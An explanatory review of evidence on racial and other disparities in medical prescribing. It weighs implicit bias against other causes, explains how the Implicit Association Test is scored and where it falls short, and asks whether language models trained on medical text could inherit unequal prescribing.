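# Implicit bias in medical prescribing, and whether AI clinical tools inherit it

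## Unequal prescribing and its possible causes

A disparity in health care is a difference in care between groups of patients, whatever its cause. The best-studied prescribing disparity in the United States concerns pain treatment in emergency departments, where Black patients receive opioids, such as morphine and oxycodone, less often than White patients do. One proposed cause is implicit bias, an association that affects a person's judgement of a group's members without intention, awareness or full control. Doctors and patients have begun to ask medical questions of language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Their training text includes medical writing about patients, and if that writing reflects unequal prescribing, a model could learn the inequality.

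### How large the gap is

The most quoted figures come from *Racial and ethnic disparities in the management of acute pain* (Lee, Le Saux and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that pooled earlier studies of US emergency departments and similar settings. It covered 7,070 White, 3,125 Black and 1,538 Hispanic patients, and reported that Black patients were 40% less likely, and Hispanic patients 30% less likely, than White patients to receive any painkiller.

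Both numbers, 0.60 and 0.70, are odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 70% of White patients got a painkiller, their odds would be 70 to 30, and an odds ratio of 0.60 would mean that about 58% of Black patients got one. That gap is serious, but it would make Black patients about a sixth less likely to be treated, not 40% less likely, as the ratio is easily misread to mean.

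The two figures also come from different models. The 0.60 comes from a random-effects model, which lets the true gap vary between studies, while the 0.70 comes from a fixed-effects model, which assumes the gap is the same in every study. Under random effects, the figure for Hispanic patients is 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 1.09, which includes 1 (no difference). The gap for Black patients holds under either model. The random-effects figures are safer to rely on because results vary considerably across the underlying studies, and five of those on broken long bones found no significant link with race or ethnicity.

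Newer data show a smaller gap. *Racial Disparities in Opioid Prescribing in the United States* (Hirani, Benkli et al., 2024) pooled an earlier meta-analysis with eleven later studies and found odds ratios for receiving an opioid of 0.83 for Black patients and 0.80 for Hispanic patients. It found no significant difference for either group in the odds of receiving any painkiller. This suggests the disparity lies more in which painkiller patients get than in whether they get one.

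*Trends in racial inequalities* (Thompson, Stathi and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in national survey data on 203,854 emergency visits for pain between 1999 and 2020. White patients were discharged with an opioid prescription after 40% of visits, compared with 32% for Black patients. Black patients were 1.25 times as likely as White patients to get only a non-opioid painkiller. The gap did not meaningfully change over the 22 years.

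The gap seen in emergency departments does not appear everywhere. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Prescribing of Pain Medication* (Thompson, Stathi and colleagues, 2024) found no significant difference in primary care office visits between Black patients (15.6% received an opioid) and White patients (14.5%), though Hispanic patients received opioids less often than non-Hispanic patients (11.2% against 14.8%). *Disparities in postoperative opioid prescribing by race and ethnicity*, an analysis of Northern California surgery records from 2015 to 2020, found that Black patients were prescribed an average of 6.4% more opioid than White patients, while Hispanic and Asian patients were prescribed somewhat less. Anyone who attributes the emergency-department gap to a general association about Black patients has to explain why the gap is absent in primary care and reversed after surgery.

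Opioids are also an awkward test case because more of the drug is not clearly better care. Semaglutide and tirzepatide, newer drugs for diabetes and obesity, are a useful comparison. *Socioeconomic Factors and Initiation of Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Decker, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) covers all 13.9 million patients aged 65 or over with type 2 diabetes in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. In 2023, 4.8% of them started one of the two drugs, and the adjusted odds of starting were 0.72 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. The Black–White difference is much smaller in prescribing for obesity. AJMC (2025), a managed-care news outlet, reported rates of 2.3% for Black patients, 2.4% for White patients, 1.8% for Hispanic patients and 1.7% for Asian patients.

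### What could produce it

These numbers don't show what caused the differences or which group got the right treatment. At least six explanations are possible: differences in severity or other clinical facts, insurance, the hospital or pharmacy a patient can reach, what the patient wants, explicit prejudice, and implicit bias. Several could apply at once.

Most datasets do not record which treatment patients wanted. *Patient Preference and Risk Assessment in Opioid Prescribing Disparities* (Engel-Rebitzer, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) re-analysed a trial in four academic emergency departments whose staff had asked patients with back pain, neck pain or kidney-stone pain which treatment they preferred. Preferences did not differ significantly by race, but prescribing did, with 33.7% of White patients and 12.2% of Black patients receiving an opioid prescription. Among patients who wanted an opioid,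 the figures were 47.2% and 20.7%. Among those who did not, they were 25.2% and 7.1%, so part of the gap consists of White patients getting opioids they had not asked for. Patient preferences therefore seem a poor explanation for the gap in this trial, and it also seems doubtful that the White rate is the correct one.

Milder pain is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap than it first appears, because analysts can adjust only for pain scores that were recorded. Thompson and colleagues adjusted their emergency-department figures for the type and severity of pain, and the gap barely changed. In an article for Fortune (2023), they added that neither type nor severity differed significantly by race. But Brunson, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity and Prehospital Use of Opioid or Ketamine Analgesia*, studied more than 4.7 million US ambulance encounters and found that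 crews were less likely to record a pain score for injured patients from minority groups. Among patients with a high recorded score, Black patients were still less likely than White patients to get pain relief, which is difficult to attribute to milder pain.

Differences in insurance coverage should have narrowed the opioid gap in the primary-care data. Black and Hispanic patients were about twice as likely as others to have Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and Medicaid patients were more likely to receive opioids than privately insured ones. Cost can matter more for expensive drugs, where it affects whether patients fill a prescription after the clinician has written it. Sarpatwari, Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonist Order Fills and Out-of-Pocket Costs*, followed 9,848 orders for drugs of the semaglutide type in one Colorado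 health system. All the patients had insurance, but they filled only 60% of the orders. The rate was 60.9% among White patients, 58.4% among Hispanic patients and 55.3% among Black patients. Insurance claims, the kind of data Decker and colleagues used, combine the doctor's decision to prescribe with everything that happens before the patient collects the drug.

Some of the gap arises from where people get their care. If Black patients more often attend hospitals that prescribe sparingly to everyone, a national gap will appear even if no doctor treats any two patients differently. When Engel-Rebitzer and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital, the Black–White odds ratio rose from 0.42 to 0.59, which was still significantly below equality. Ly (2021), in *Association of Patient Race and Ethnicity With Differences in Opioid Prescribing*, compared patients of the same physician,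 using data on 274,771 Medicare patients with new low back pain. Differences between physicians accounted for 40% of the gap between White patients and those of minority groups. The other 60% remained within individual practices, where the average physician prescribed an opioid to 11.5% of White and 9.9% of Black patients. This comparison comes nearest to isolating the prescriber's role, but the 60% also includes the effects of any other differences between patients of the same doctor, including what they ask for.

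Supply is the clearest example of a cause outside the clinician's mind. Hu, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Distribution of opioid analgesics by community racial/ethnic and socioeconomic profiles, 2011-2021*, used national distribution records to measure how much oxycodone, hydrocodone and morphine reached each part of the country. Communities where most residents were not White received at least 40% less per person than majority-White communities, at every level of deprivation, so poverty does not account for the difference. In the least deprived areas, the quarterly averages per person were equivalent to 46.0 milligrams of morphine in mostly non-White communities and 82.8 in majority-White ones. In the most deprived areas, they were 78.0 and 134.4. Even when an unprejudiced doctor writes a prescription in a mostly non-White community, the patient may struggle to find a pharmacy with the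 drug in stock. But pharmacies tend to order what local doctors prescribe, so unequal prescribing could also cause some of the shortfall.

The remaining possible cause is the clinician's own attitudes. Explicit bias is an attitude or belief about a group that a person knows they hold and could report. Implicit bias, as defined above, includes implicit prejudice, which links a group to good or bad, and implicit stereotypes, which link it to a trait such as "uncooperative". A doctor who feels no hostility towards a group might still associate it with drug misuse, and that stereotype could affect an opioid prescription more than hostility would.

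Clinicians may also rely on generalisations about a group when they lack information about the individual, which economists call statistical discrimination. Engel-Rebitzer and colleagues could test this because the trial had randomly assigned some clinicians to receive a form stating the patient's preference and measured risk of opioid misuse. The form did not reduce the overall gap, which suggests that a lack of these two facts was not the main cause. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

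None of these datasets includes a measure of clinicians' attitudes. Implicit bias is one possible explanation for the prescribing differences that remain after adjustment, but those differences also reflect any other causes that nobody recorded.

### *Unequal Treatment* and the turn to unconscious bias

Clinician bias, the explanation that is hardest to observe, owes much of its prominence in medicine to *Unequal Treatment*, a 2003 report that Congress commissioned from the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies. The report's committee concluded that racial and ethnic minorities tend to receive lower-quality care even after researchers control for insurance and income. It held health systems, administrators, clinicians and patients all partly responsible, and found evidence that stereotyping, biases and uncertainty among clinicians can contribute during the clinical encounter.

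The National Academies committee defined "discrimination" broadly, as differences in care that emerge from prejudice, stereotyping, or uncertainty in communication and decision-making, so a clinician can discriminate under this definition without meaning to. The committee specified that it did not intend the word in its legal sense.

Justman (2025), in *Theory vs. Evidence*, a hostile but well-documented critique, traces how unconscious bias came to be used as an explanation for disparities in care. Studies in the 1990s had found disparities but could not explain them. Harris and colleagues examined 1.7 million hospital discharge records and found Black patients less likely to receive major procedures in 37 of 77 conditions, but they declined to infer bias because the records lacked the clinical and economic detail needed to rule out other causes. Meanwhile, the psychologists Anthony Greenwald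 and Mahzarin Banaji were arguing that stereotyping often works outside awareness. Greenwald later co-developed the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task meant to detect such unconscious associations. Michelle van Ryn applied the idea to medicine, and the committee cited her work repeatedly. The committee acknowledged that it needed the theory because little research existed on how a patient's race influences a physician's decisions.

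The one experiment on decisions that the committee discussed at length also had problems. In 1999 Schulman and colleagues showed 720 physicians videotapes of Black and White actors giving identical accounts of chest pain. The press reported that physicians were 40% less likely to refer Black patients and women for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive heart test. This figure was another odds ratio misread as a probability. Schwartz and colleagues checked the referral rates and found that physicians had referred Black men, White men and White women at the same rate, 90%, and Black women at a rate 12% lower. The journal's editors then acknowledged that the result depended largely on responses to one actress, and that the article had overstated the evidence of racism and sexism.

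Justman concludes from this that the theory of unconscious bias was used to make up for missing evidence. That is a largely fair description of 2003, when the committee itself concluded only that bias "may contribute" and called for more research. He is less persuasive when he calls a bias against Black women but not Black men ludicrous, since a stereotype can attach to a combination of race and sex. A more serious problem with the experiment is that it had two Black actresses, too few to separate the effect of a patient's identity from the effect of a performance.

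### From association to prescription

Language models lengthen the hypothesis that *Unequal Treatment* made familiar. Written out in full, it has six links:

1. Association: a clinician links a group of patients to a trait or to a feeling, without intending to.
2. Decision: the link tilts what the clinician prescribes.
3. Record: the prescription, and the clinician's reasons for it, go into notes, databases and eventually the medical literature.
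4. Model: a language model learns from text of this kind.
5. Advice: the model's recommendation for a new patient varies with the patient's race, sex or class when the clinical facts do not.
6. Prescription: a clinician or patient acts on the recommendation.

Evidence for one link in the chain from clinician bias to model bias is not evidence for the next. A clinician may hold an implicit association but still prescribe evenly, and a model may absorb a pattern that its developers later train away. Disparities in human prescribing are why studies such as *Beyond Binary Audits* (Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard, 2026) test models on opioid decisions, but a model could inherit those disparities even if implicit bias had caused none of them. Hospitals that prescribe sparingly and pharmacies that are understocked can also make prescribing records unequal, and a model trained on those records cannot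 distinguish these effects from those of biased decisions.

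## How an association could change a prescription

An association can affect a prescription only through a judgement about the patient. The usual account has four steps. A clinician places the patient in a group, often at a glance or from a name. The group brings a stereotype to mind. The stereotype affects a judgement that the clinical facts leave open, such as how bad the pain is, or whether the patient will take a drug as directed or misuse it. The clinician then uses that judgement to decide whether the patient meets their standard for prescribing.

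*Implicit bias in healthcare professionals*, FitzGerald and Hurst's 2017 review of 42 studies, gives the example of a doctor who wants to treat everyone equally but perceives a Black patient as less competent and so decides not to prescribe. Stone and Moskowitz argue in *Non-conscious bias in medical decision making* that even educated, egalitarian people can do this without noticing.

Some evidence supports the early steps. In two experiments that FitzGerald and Hurst summarise, Moskowitz and colleagues flashed faces at doctors too briefly for them to notice, then timed their reactions to the names of diseases. After a Black face, the doctors reacted faster to conditions that fit a stereotype of Black patients. These included obesity and drug use, which have no biological link to race. But the experiments had only 16 and 11 doctors.

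The evidence on how people judge pain is broader. Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain*, found that White and Black Americans, including registered nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain than White people. They traced the assumption to beliefs about status and hardship rather than to race itself. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites a study that compared doctors' pain ratings with their patients' own. The doctors underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients.

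### Why only borderline patients lose out

Suppose a doctor prescribes an opioid whenever they rate a patient's pain at 7 out of 10 or higher, and a stereotype lowers their ratings for Black patients by half a point. A Black patient they would otherwise have rated 9 is rated 8.5 and still gets the drug, while one they would have rated 5 is rated 4.5 and goes without it either way. The stereotype changes the prescription only for Black patients they would otherwise have rated at least 7 but below 7.5.

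If the doctor's unshifted estimates for 100 patients range evenly from 4 to 9, 40 would get an opioid without the shift and 30 with it. The error is too small for the doctor to notice, but it changes the decision for 10 patients. It would change no decisions if all the unshifted estimates were 8 or 9.

Suspicion of misuse could have the same effect without changing the doctor's pain estimate. A doctor who required a pain level of 7.5 before prescribing to patients they trusted less would turn away the same ten people, and the prescribing records would look identical.

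On this account, gaps should shrink when a patient clearly needs a painkiller, as may be the case with an obvious fracture. The evidence is mixed. The five broken-bone studies with no significant gap in Lee and colleagues' meta-analysis fit the prediction. But Hoffman and colleagues cite an emergency-room study of limb fractures in which 57% of Black patients and 74% of White patients received painkillers, although both groups reported similar pain.

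### Activating a stereotype and acting on it

A person can think of a stereotype without acting on it. In *Stereotypes and Prejudice*, the psychologist Patricia Devine (1989) separated two processes that earlier writers had tended to merge. The first, activation, is automatic. Meeting a member of a group brings the culture's stereotype of that group to mind, whether or not the person believes it. The second is acting on the stereotype, which a person can stop with intention and attention.

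She attributes the difference to children learning stereotypes before they can question them. An adult who later rejects a stereotype therefore has an old, well-practised association and a newer belief that contradicts it, and the old association comes to mind more easily.

Devine tested the idea in three studies. In the first, 40 White psychology students listed the contents of the cultural stereotype of Black people, regardless of their own beliefs, and then filled in a questionnaire on racial attitudes. The more and less prejudiced students produced similar lists, and two judges could not tell from a list which group its writer belonged to. In the second, she brought the stereotype to mind in a way that participants could not consciously monitor, then asked them to evaluate ambiguous behaviour by a person of unstated race. Both the more and less prejudiced participants judged the behaviour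 in line with the stereotype. In the third, participants wrote down their thoughts deliberately, and only the less prejudiced ones replaced stereotyped thoughts with egalitarian ones.

Correction also takes time. Devine drew on an experiment by Neely, who told people to expect the name of a bird after the word "body". When the second word came a quarter of a second later, "body" still helped people recognise related words such as "arm". When it came two seconds later, the instruction had overridden the old association.

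A prescribing decision takes far longer than two seconds, so a doctor who rejects a stereotype has time to set it aside. But they have to suspect that the stereotype is affecting them and have attention to spare. Fatigue, time pressure and too much information make that harder, and all three are common in emergency departments.

Justman objects that an involuntary bias should distort practice wherever it exists, and that a theory compatible with both biased and unbiased decisions explains neither. Devine's distinction answers the first objection, since only activation is supposed to be involuntary. The second is still a problem, because if researchers treat biased prescribing as evidence of activation and even-handed prescribing as evidence of successful correction, no result could count against the theory. They can test it only if they say beforehand when correction should fail.

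In *Racial-Ethnic Biases, Time Pressure, and Medical Decisions*, Stepanikova (2012) tested whether time pressure changes how racial associations affect doctors' decisions. She showed doctors words about race too briefly for them to read consciously, a method called subliminal priming. The doctors then responded to a vignette, a written or filmed patient case. Under higher time pressure, priming with words about Black or Hispanic people led to less serious diagnoses, and priming with words about Black people also led to fewer referrals to a specialist. Neither effect appeared under lower time pressure.

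That is the pattern Devine's account predicts, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Stepanikova had only 81 family doctors and general internists to divide between different primes, and only 2% of the doctors she emailed took part. FitzGerald and Hurst class the study as exploratory. It also measured diagnosis and referral rather than prescribing, so any effect on prescriptions is an inference.

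### False beliefs about bodies

A doctor may also undertreat a patient because of a mistaken belief. The doctor can report such a belief when asked, and a teacher can correct it with facts, so it differs from implicit bias, although it is often described that way.

The best-known evidence comes from Hoffman and colleagues. They first asked 92 White adults without medical training to rate the pain that a Black or a White person would feel in 18 situations, such as slamming a hand in a car door. Participants then rated 15 statements about biological differences between Black and White people on a six-point scale from "definitely untrue" to "definitely true". Eleven of the statements were false, such as the claim that Black people's blood clots faster. About 73% rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. Participants who endorsed more false statements rated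 the Black person's pain lower than the White person's, while those who endorsed few showed no difference.

The second study included 418 medical students and residents (qualified doctors still in specialist training), and its main analysis used the 222 who were White, US-born native English speakers. Each participant read two cases, one about a Black patient and one about a White patient. One patient had an ankle fracture and the other a kidney stone, and the researchers varied which patient had which condition. They indicated race through a name and an explicit label. Participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10, wrote down the medication they would recommend, and later rated the same 15 statements.

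Half of these trainees endorsed at least one false statement. That figure is easy to exaggerate, because it includes anyone who marked a single item "possibly true", and three of the eleven false items credited White people with the stronger bodies. On average, trainees endorsed about 12% of the false items. Support also varied by item and by stage of training:

| Statement endorsed as at least possibly true | First-year students | Second-year students | Third-year students | Residents |
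|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people's skin is thicker | 40% | 42% | 22% | 25% |
| Black people's blood clots more quickly | 29% | 17% | 3% | 4% |
| Black people's nerve endings are less sensitive | 8% | 14% | 0% | 4% |

Trainees with more false beliefs (one standard deviation above the average) rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's and were about 15 percentage points less likely to recommend an accurate treatment for the Black patient. Trainees with fewer false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher and showed no significant difference in treatment. The more a trainee's pain ratings favoured the White patient, the more their treatment recommendations tended to as well (correlation 0.46). When the researchers accounted for the difference in pain ratings, false beliefs no longer predicted the difference in treatment. This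 is consistent with false beliefs affecting treatment by lowering the estimate of pain.

The study supports the popular account of it less strongly than its fame suggests. The trainees as a group did not underrate Black patients' pain; one half of the sample tended to rate it lower than White patients' pain, and the other half tended to rate it higher. The two halves also differed mainly in how they rated the *White* patient, which is odd if the cause is a belief that Black people are tougher. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that sympathy for one's own group may play a role.

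The treatment result is fragile too. Its p value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, was 0.018 in the main analysis but 0.061 in a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. The study also counted a treatment choice as "accurate" if it was an opioid or similar drug, because most of ten experienced doctors had recommended one. By that standard, one of the ten would have been inaccurate about the ankle and two about the kidney stone.

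In a follow-up, *False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment and treatment*, Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) analysed the non-White trainees from the same survey. These trainees held false beliefs about as often as the White trainees did, and 42% thought it at least possible that Black people have thicker skin. Yet their beliefs did not predict any racial difference in pain ratings or treatment. The sample was smaller, but the contrast with White trainees was statistically significant. Either these trainees did not apply the beliefs to patients or they corrected for them, so holding a false belief does not seem to be enough to produce biased treatment. In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) later looked for the same beliefs in language models.

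Clinicians sometimes voice stereotypes openly. *"Morbus Mediterraneus" and its impact on medical care in Germany* (Pérez Rosal, Faber and Williams, 2025) describes a mock diagnosis that some German clinicians give to patients, often women of Mediterranean background, whom they suspect of exaggerating their pain. These clinicians might well prescribe less, but a test for hidden associations would be a poor way to find out why, because the stereotype isn't hidden.

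### Reasoning from group averages

Statistical discrimination can also lead a clinician to treat two groups differently, even without hostility or errors in arithmetic. Suppose a doctor believes that 20% of men and 10% of women with chest pain have heart disease, and that certain symptoms are four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without. By Bayes' rule, the symptoms multiply the odds of disease by four. For a man with those symptoms, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. For a woman, they rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%.

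Maserejian, Lutfey and McKinlay (2009) tested whether reasoning of this kind explains why doctors are less certain of heart disease in women. They showed 256 US primary care doctors standardised presentations of the main symptoms of heart disease, varying the patient's gender, race, age and social class. They also asked the doctors how common the disease is in men and women generally. About 48% thought it was more common in men, and 45% thought it was about equally common in both.

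Adjusting for doctors' beliefs about prevalence did not shrink the gap in certainty, which suggests that those beliefs did not cause it. Forty-eight percent of the doctors gave assessments of the individual patient that were inconsistent with their own view of the population. Maserejian and colleagues proposed that researchers look at personal stereotypes instead.

Besides stereotypes, another possible explanation is that doctors believe heart disease is equally common in both sexes but that these symptoms are a weaker sign of it in women. The study asked only about the starting odds, but Bayes' rule also depends on how strongly the symptoms indicate disease. Later research by Lisa Welch and colleagues gives some support to this explanation. According to the Spokane Journal's *Women's atypical symptoms said to slow cardiac treatment*, they found that doctors who believe women have atypical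 symptoms are less certain when diagnosing heart disease in women. Some of the less certain doctors were also less likely to order the medications and tests that an urgent case calls for. That belief may be wrong or misapplied, but doctors can state it, and it concerns symptoms rather than women's worth or character.

### Worse conversations

Bias could affect the visit itself as well as the clinician's judgement. A doctor who talks over a patient may never learn that the last painkiller failed, and a patient who distrusts the doctor may not collect the drug. Studies that use written vignettes cannot detect these effects because the clinician doesn't talk with a patient.

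Cooper and colleagues (2012) compared the IAT scores of 40 primary care clinicians with audio recordings of their visits and with patients' ratings. FitzGerald and Hurst report that the clinicians with stronger implicit race bias, or a stronger implicit stereotype about which patients comply with treatment, communicated less well with patients and were rated lower by them, particularly when the patients were Black. According to a Johns Hopkins account in PsyPost, *‘Unconscious’ racial bias among doctors linked to poor communication with patients* (2012), the more biased doctors tended to dominate conversations with Black patients, who felt less involved in decisions and reported less trust.

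Penner and colleagues (2010) studied 15 resident physicians, 12 of whom identified as Indian, Pakistani or Asian. The group showed no implicit race bias on average. They found that Black patients reacted less positively to doctors who scored low on explicit bias but relatively high on implicit bias than to doctors who scored low on both or high on both. Psychologists call this combination aversive racism, in which a person sincerely endorses equality but has negative associations that show in their manner. The idea is plausible, but dividing 15 doctors into types leaves very few of each.

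The newest study, *Clinician Bias and Patient Experience in Cancer Genetic Counseling* (Hagiwara, Shin and colleagues, 2026), did not reproduce the pattern. It followed 83 Black and 102 White patients who saw 15 genetic counsellors about inherited cancer risk. The counsellors took two IATs, one for prejudice and one for the stereotype that White patients are more medically cooperative. They also rated how warmly they felt towards each group and how much they agreed with stereotypes, including 34 items specific to medicine, such as whether patients follow advice.

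Among Black patients, neither IAT score correlated significantly with any rating of the session. However, agreement with medical stereotypes favouring White patients was associated with a weaker working relationship (correlations of −0.32 to −0.39), lower satisfaction and more difficulty in deciding about genetic testing. These associations remained after adjustment for the characteristics of patients and counsellors, but were absent among White patients. In one adjusted analysis, higher implicit prejudice was associated with a weaker bond for Black patients relative to White patients, but that difference was no longer significant once the model included the other kinds of bias.

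Hagiwara and colleagues suggest that counsellors' training in communication, and sessions of about 45 minutes, may help them see patients as individuals. That would fit Devine's view that correction needs time and attention, and it would also mean that the result might not apply in a hurried emergency department. The study also had bias scores from only 15 counsellors, regardless of how many patients took part, so two or three unusual counsellors could have produced the link with explicit stereotypes or hidden one with the IAT.

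## Measuring implicit bias in clinicians

Researchers measure implicit bias indirectly because clinicians may be unaware of their biases or unwilling to admit them. The Implicit Association Test times how quickly clinicians sort faces and words. This may reveal the associations they make, but the task involves no medical decision. Vignette experiments change a fictional patient's identity and check whether clinicians choose a different treatment, but they do not show why the choice changed.

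### How the Implicit Association Test works

In the race version of the test, faces of Black and White people and words with good or bad meanings, such as "pleasure" and "awful", appear on a screen one at a time. The person sorts each one by pressing a left or right key, as quickly as they can without making mistakes. The test relies on people sorting faster when they already associate the categories that share a key.

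Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, set out the standard sequence of seven blocks. Applied to race, it looks like this:

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | White faces | Black faces |
| 2 | 20 | Good words | Bad words |
| 3 | 20 | White faces and good words | Black faces and bad words |
| 4 | 40 | White faces and good words | Black faces and bad words |
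| 5 | 20 | Black faces | White faces |
| 6 | 20 | Black faces and good words | White faces and bad words |
| 7 | 40 | Black faces and good words | White faces and bad words |

People learn the keys in the first two blocks. In blocks 3 and 4, faces and words alternate, with one key for White faces and good words and the other for Black faces and bad words. The keys for the faces are switched in block 5, so Black faces share a key with good words in blocks 6 and 7. Someone who associates good more strongly with White people than with Black people should respond faster in blocks 3 and 4 than in blocks 6 and 7.

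The order of the pairings also affects speed, so half the participants start with the opposite pairing. In their own race test, Greenwald and colleagues also doubled the length of block 5 to reduce this effect.

This version measures implicit prejudice. Researchers measure implicit stereotypes by replacing the good and bad words with words for a trait, as Hagiwara and colleagues did with medical cooperation.

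### From reaction times to a D score

The result is the D score: the difference between a person's mean reaction times for the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of that person's own reaction times (a measure of how much they vary). Suppose a doctor averages 700 milliseconds when White faces share a key with good words and 850 milliseconds when Black faces do, with a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds:

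D = (850 − 700) / 300 = 0.5

Scores range from −2 to +2. By convention, a positive score on the race test means that the test-taker associates White people more strongly with good, and a negative score means the reverse.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters because people who respond slowly tend to show larger gaps in milliseconds. A slower doctor who averages 1,050 and 1,275 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 450, has a gap of 225 milliseconds instead of 150 but the same D score. The full scoring method also uses the practice trials in blocks 3 and 6 and adds a time penalty for errors.

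Researchers usually call a preference slight if the score is at least 0.15, moderate from 0.35 and strong from 0.65, so both of these doctors would have a moderate preference. The labels originally matched statistical conventions for small, medium and large effects. They describe a gap in reaction times, and nobody has shown that a doctor starts treating patients differently at 0.35 or 0.65. *Implicit Bias in Health Professionals* (2026), a review of 93 studies, found none that reported a validated or universal cut-off.

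*Self-reported impacts one year after a brief health equity/implicit bias course* (Sabin, Guenther and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for 56 US academic clinicians, about two-thirds of them doctors, who took the test in 2019. Their average on the race test was 0.27, a slight preference for White people, with a standard deviation of 0.45. If the scores followed a bell curve, about a fifth of the group would have a strong preference for White people, and more than a quarter would score below zero. On a test linking men with careers and women with family, the average was 0.33. When asked directly about race, the clinicians reported almost no preference (0.11 on a scale from −3 to +3). They had all volunteered for a study of a course on bias, so they may not be typical.

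Calling 0.27 a preference assumes that zero means no preference. Blanton and colleagues argue that the true neutral point is about half a standard deviation above zero, and that the test therefore overstates the share of people who prefer White people by about 30%. Given the spread in Sabin and colleagues' sample, the neutral point would then be about 0.22, and the average clinician would score only slightly above it.

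*Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) defends the convention that a score of zero means no difference, using a meta-analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 people. The meta-analysis relied on a theory of how three related associations should correlate if the convention is correct, and it estimated the neutral point at −0.005. This is good evidence for the convention if one accepts the theory.

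### Reliability and the link with behaviour

The same person can get quite different scores on the test on different days. Across 58 studies, Greenwald and colleagues (2021) found an average correlation of 0.50 between first and later scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Consistency within a single sitting is higher, at 0.80. The test therefore seems to measure something real on the day, but only about half of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between people.

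If a clinician scores 0.70, a strong preference, in a group with the same average and spread as Sabin and colleagues' sample, the best prediction for a second test is just under 0.5. About a third of such clinicians would score below 0.1 or above 0.9 the second time.

A single implicit bias test is too imprecise for judging an individual, as Greenwald and colleagues acknowledge, although they consider it adequate for comparing groups or studying correlations. They recommend repeating the test, much as researchers take several blood pressure readings. In one dataset, the average of eight tests per person had a reliability of 0.89.

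Researchers disagree more about whether the score predicts behaviour, and the estimates have fallen over time. Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009), in a later instalment of *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, pooled 122 reports and found an average correlation of 0.27 between IAT scores and behaviour, judgements or physical reactions. For behaviour involving Black and White people, it was 0.24. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, put the figure for race at about 0.15 and concluded that the test predicted discrimination no better than simple questionnaires did. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2019), a group that included Greenwald and Banaji, both proponents of the test, found an average of about 0.10 across 217 reports with 36,071 participants in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup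 Behavior*.

A correlation of 0.24 means that IAT scores account for about 6% of the variation in behaviour, and one of 0.10 means about 1%. Kurdi and colleagues also found that results varied widely with method. The correlation reached 0.37 in studies with the most suitable designs, such as those that compared how a person treated two groups rather than how they treated only one. But that figure comes from just 13 results.

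The test's unreliability partly explains its weak correlation with behaviour. With a reliability of 0.50, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as about 0.14, even if researchers measured behaviour perfectly. Small studies can easily miss correlations this weak. A study needs about 780 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, and few studies of clinicians are nearly that large. A null result from 40 doctors is therefore weak evidence that their implicit associations make no difference. Any large correlation in a study that small is likely to be an overestimate.

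### What the test records

Arkes and Tetlock (2004), in *Attributions of Implicit Prejudice*, objected that even a perfectly reliable score might reflect familiarity with a stereotype instead of dislike of a group. They asked whether Jesse Jackson, the Black civil rights leader, would "fail" the test. Someone who has spent a career fighting discrimination knows how often society links Black people with poverty and crime, and that knowledge could slow their responses when Black faces share a key with good words. By the same reasoning, a doctor who studies deaths among Black mothers might get a high score out of concern for those patients.

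Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation. In Greenwald and colleagues' 2003 data, a test comparing George W. Bush with Al Gore correlated at 0.69 with people's stated views of the two candidates. Bush and Gore voters had lived through the same campaign, so a test that measured only what they had all heard would not have separated them so well. On the race test, the correlation with stated attitudes was only 0.29, so familiarity may explain more of those scores. The correlation may also be lower because people are less candid about race than about politics.

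Devine argues that a stereotype can affect a hurried judgement even when the person rejects it, so whether a doctor agrees with the association may not matter much for prescribing.

Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick (2022) make a different criticism in *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures*. They reserve "implicit bias" for cases in which people are unaware that someone's group affects how they treat that person. An IAT score shows only that group membership affects performance on a sorting task. People can often predict their own results, which is evidence against the idea that the test reveals something hidden from them. A doctor with any IAT score could also be unaware that a patient's race had affected a prescription. Gawronski and colleagues therefore want researchers to study unnoticed effects on behaviour directly.

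The test's defenders accept much of this. Greenwald and colleagues (2021) define "implicit" as "indirectly measured" and say that psychologists have had good reason since the early 1990s not to treat indirect measures as pure indicators of unconscious thought. They prefer their definition because researchers can agree more easily on whether a measure is indirect than on whether a mental process is automatic. This is a reasonable defence of the test, but it means abandoning the popular claim that a high score reveals an unconscious bias. A clinician's D score is evidence of an association, and other studies are needed to test whether the association affects the clinician's decisions and whether the clinician notices.

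### Changing only the patient

A vignette experiment measures how a patient's identity affects clinicians' decisions. Researchers write or film a case, make versions that differ only in the patient's identity, and randomly assign clinicians to them. If clinicians who see the White version prescribe an opioid more often than those who see the Black version, and chance is an unlikely explanation, then the patient's race affected the decision. Researchers have since adapted this design to language models in counterfactual audits.

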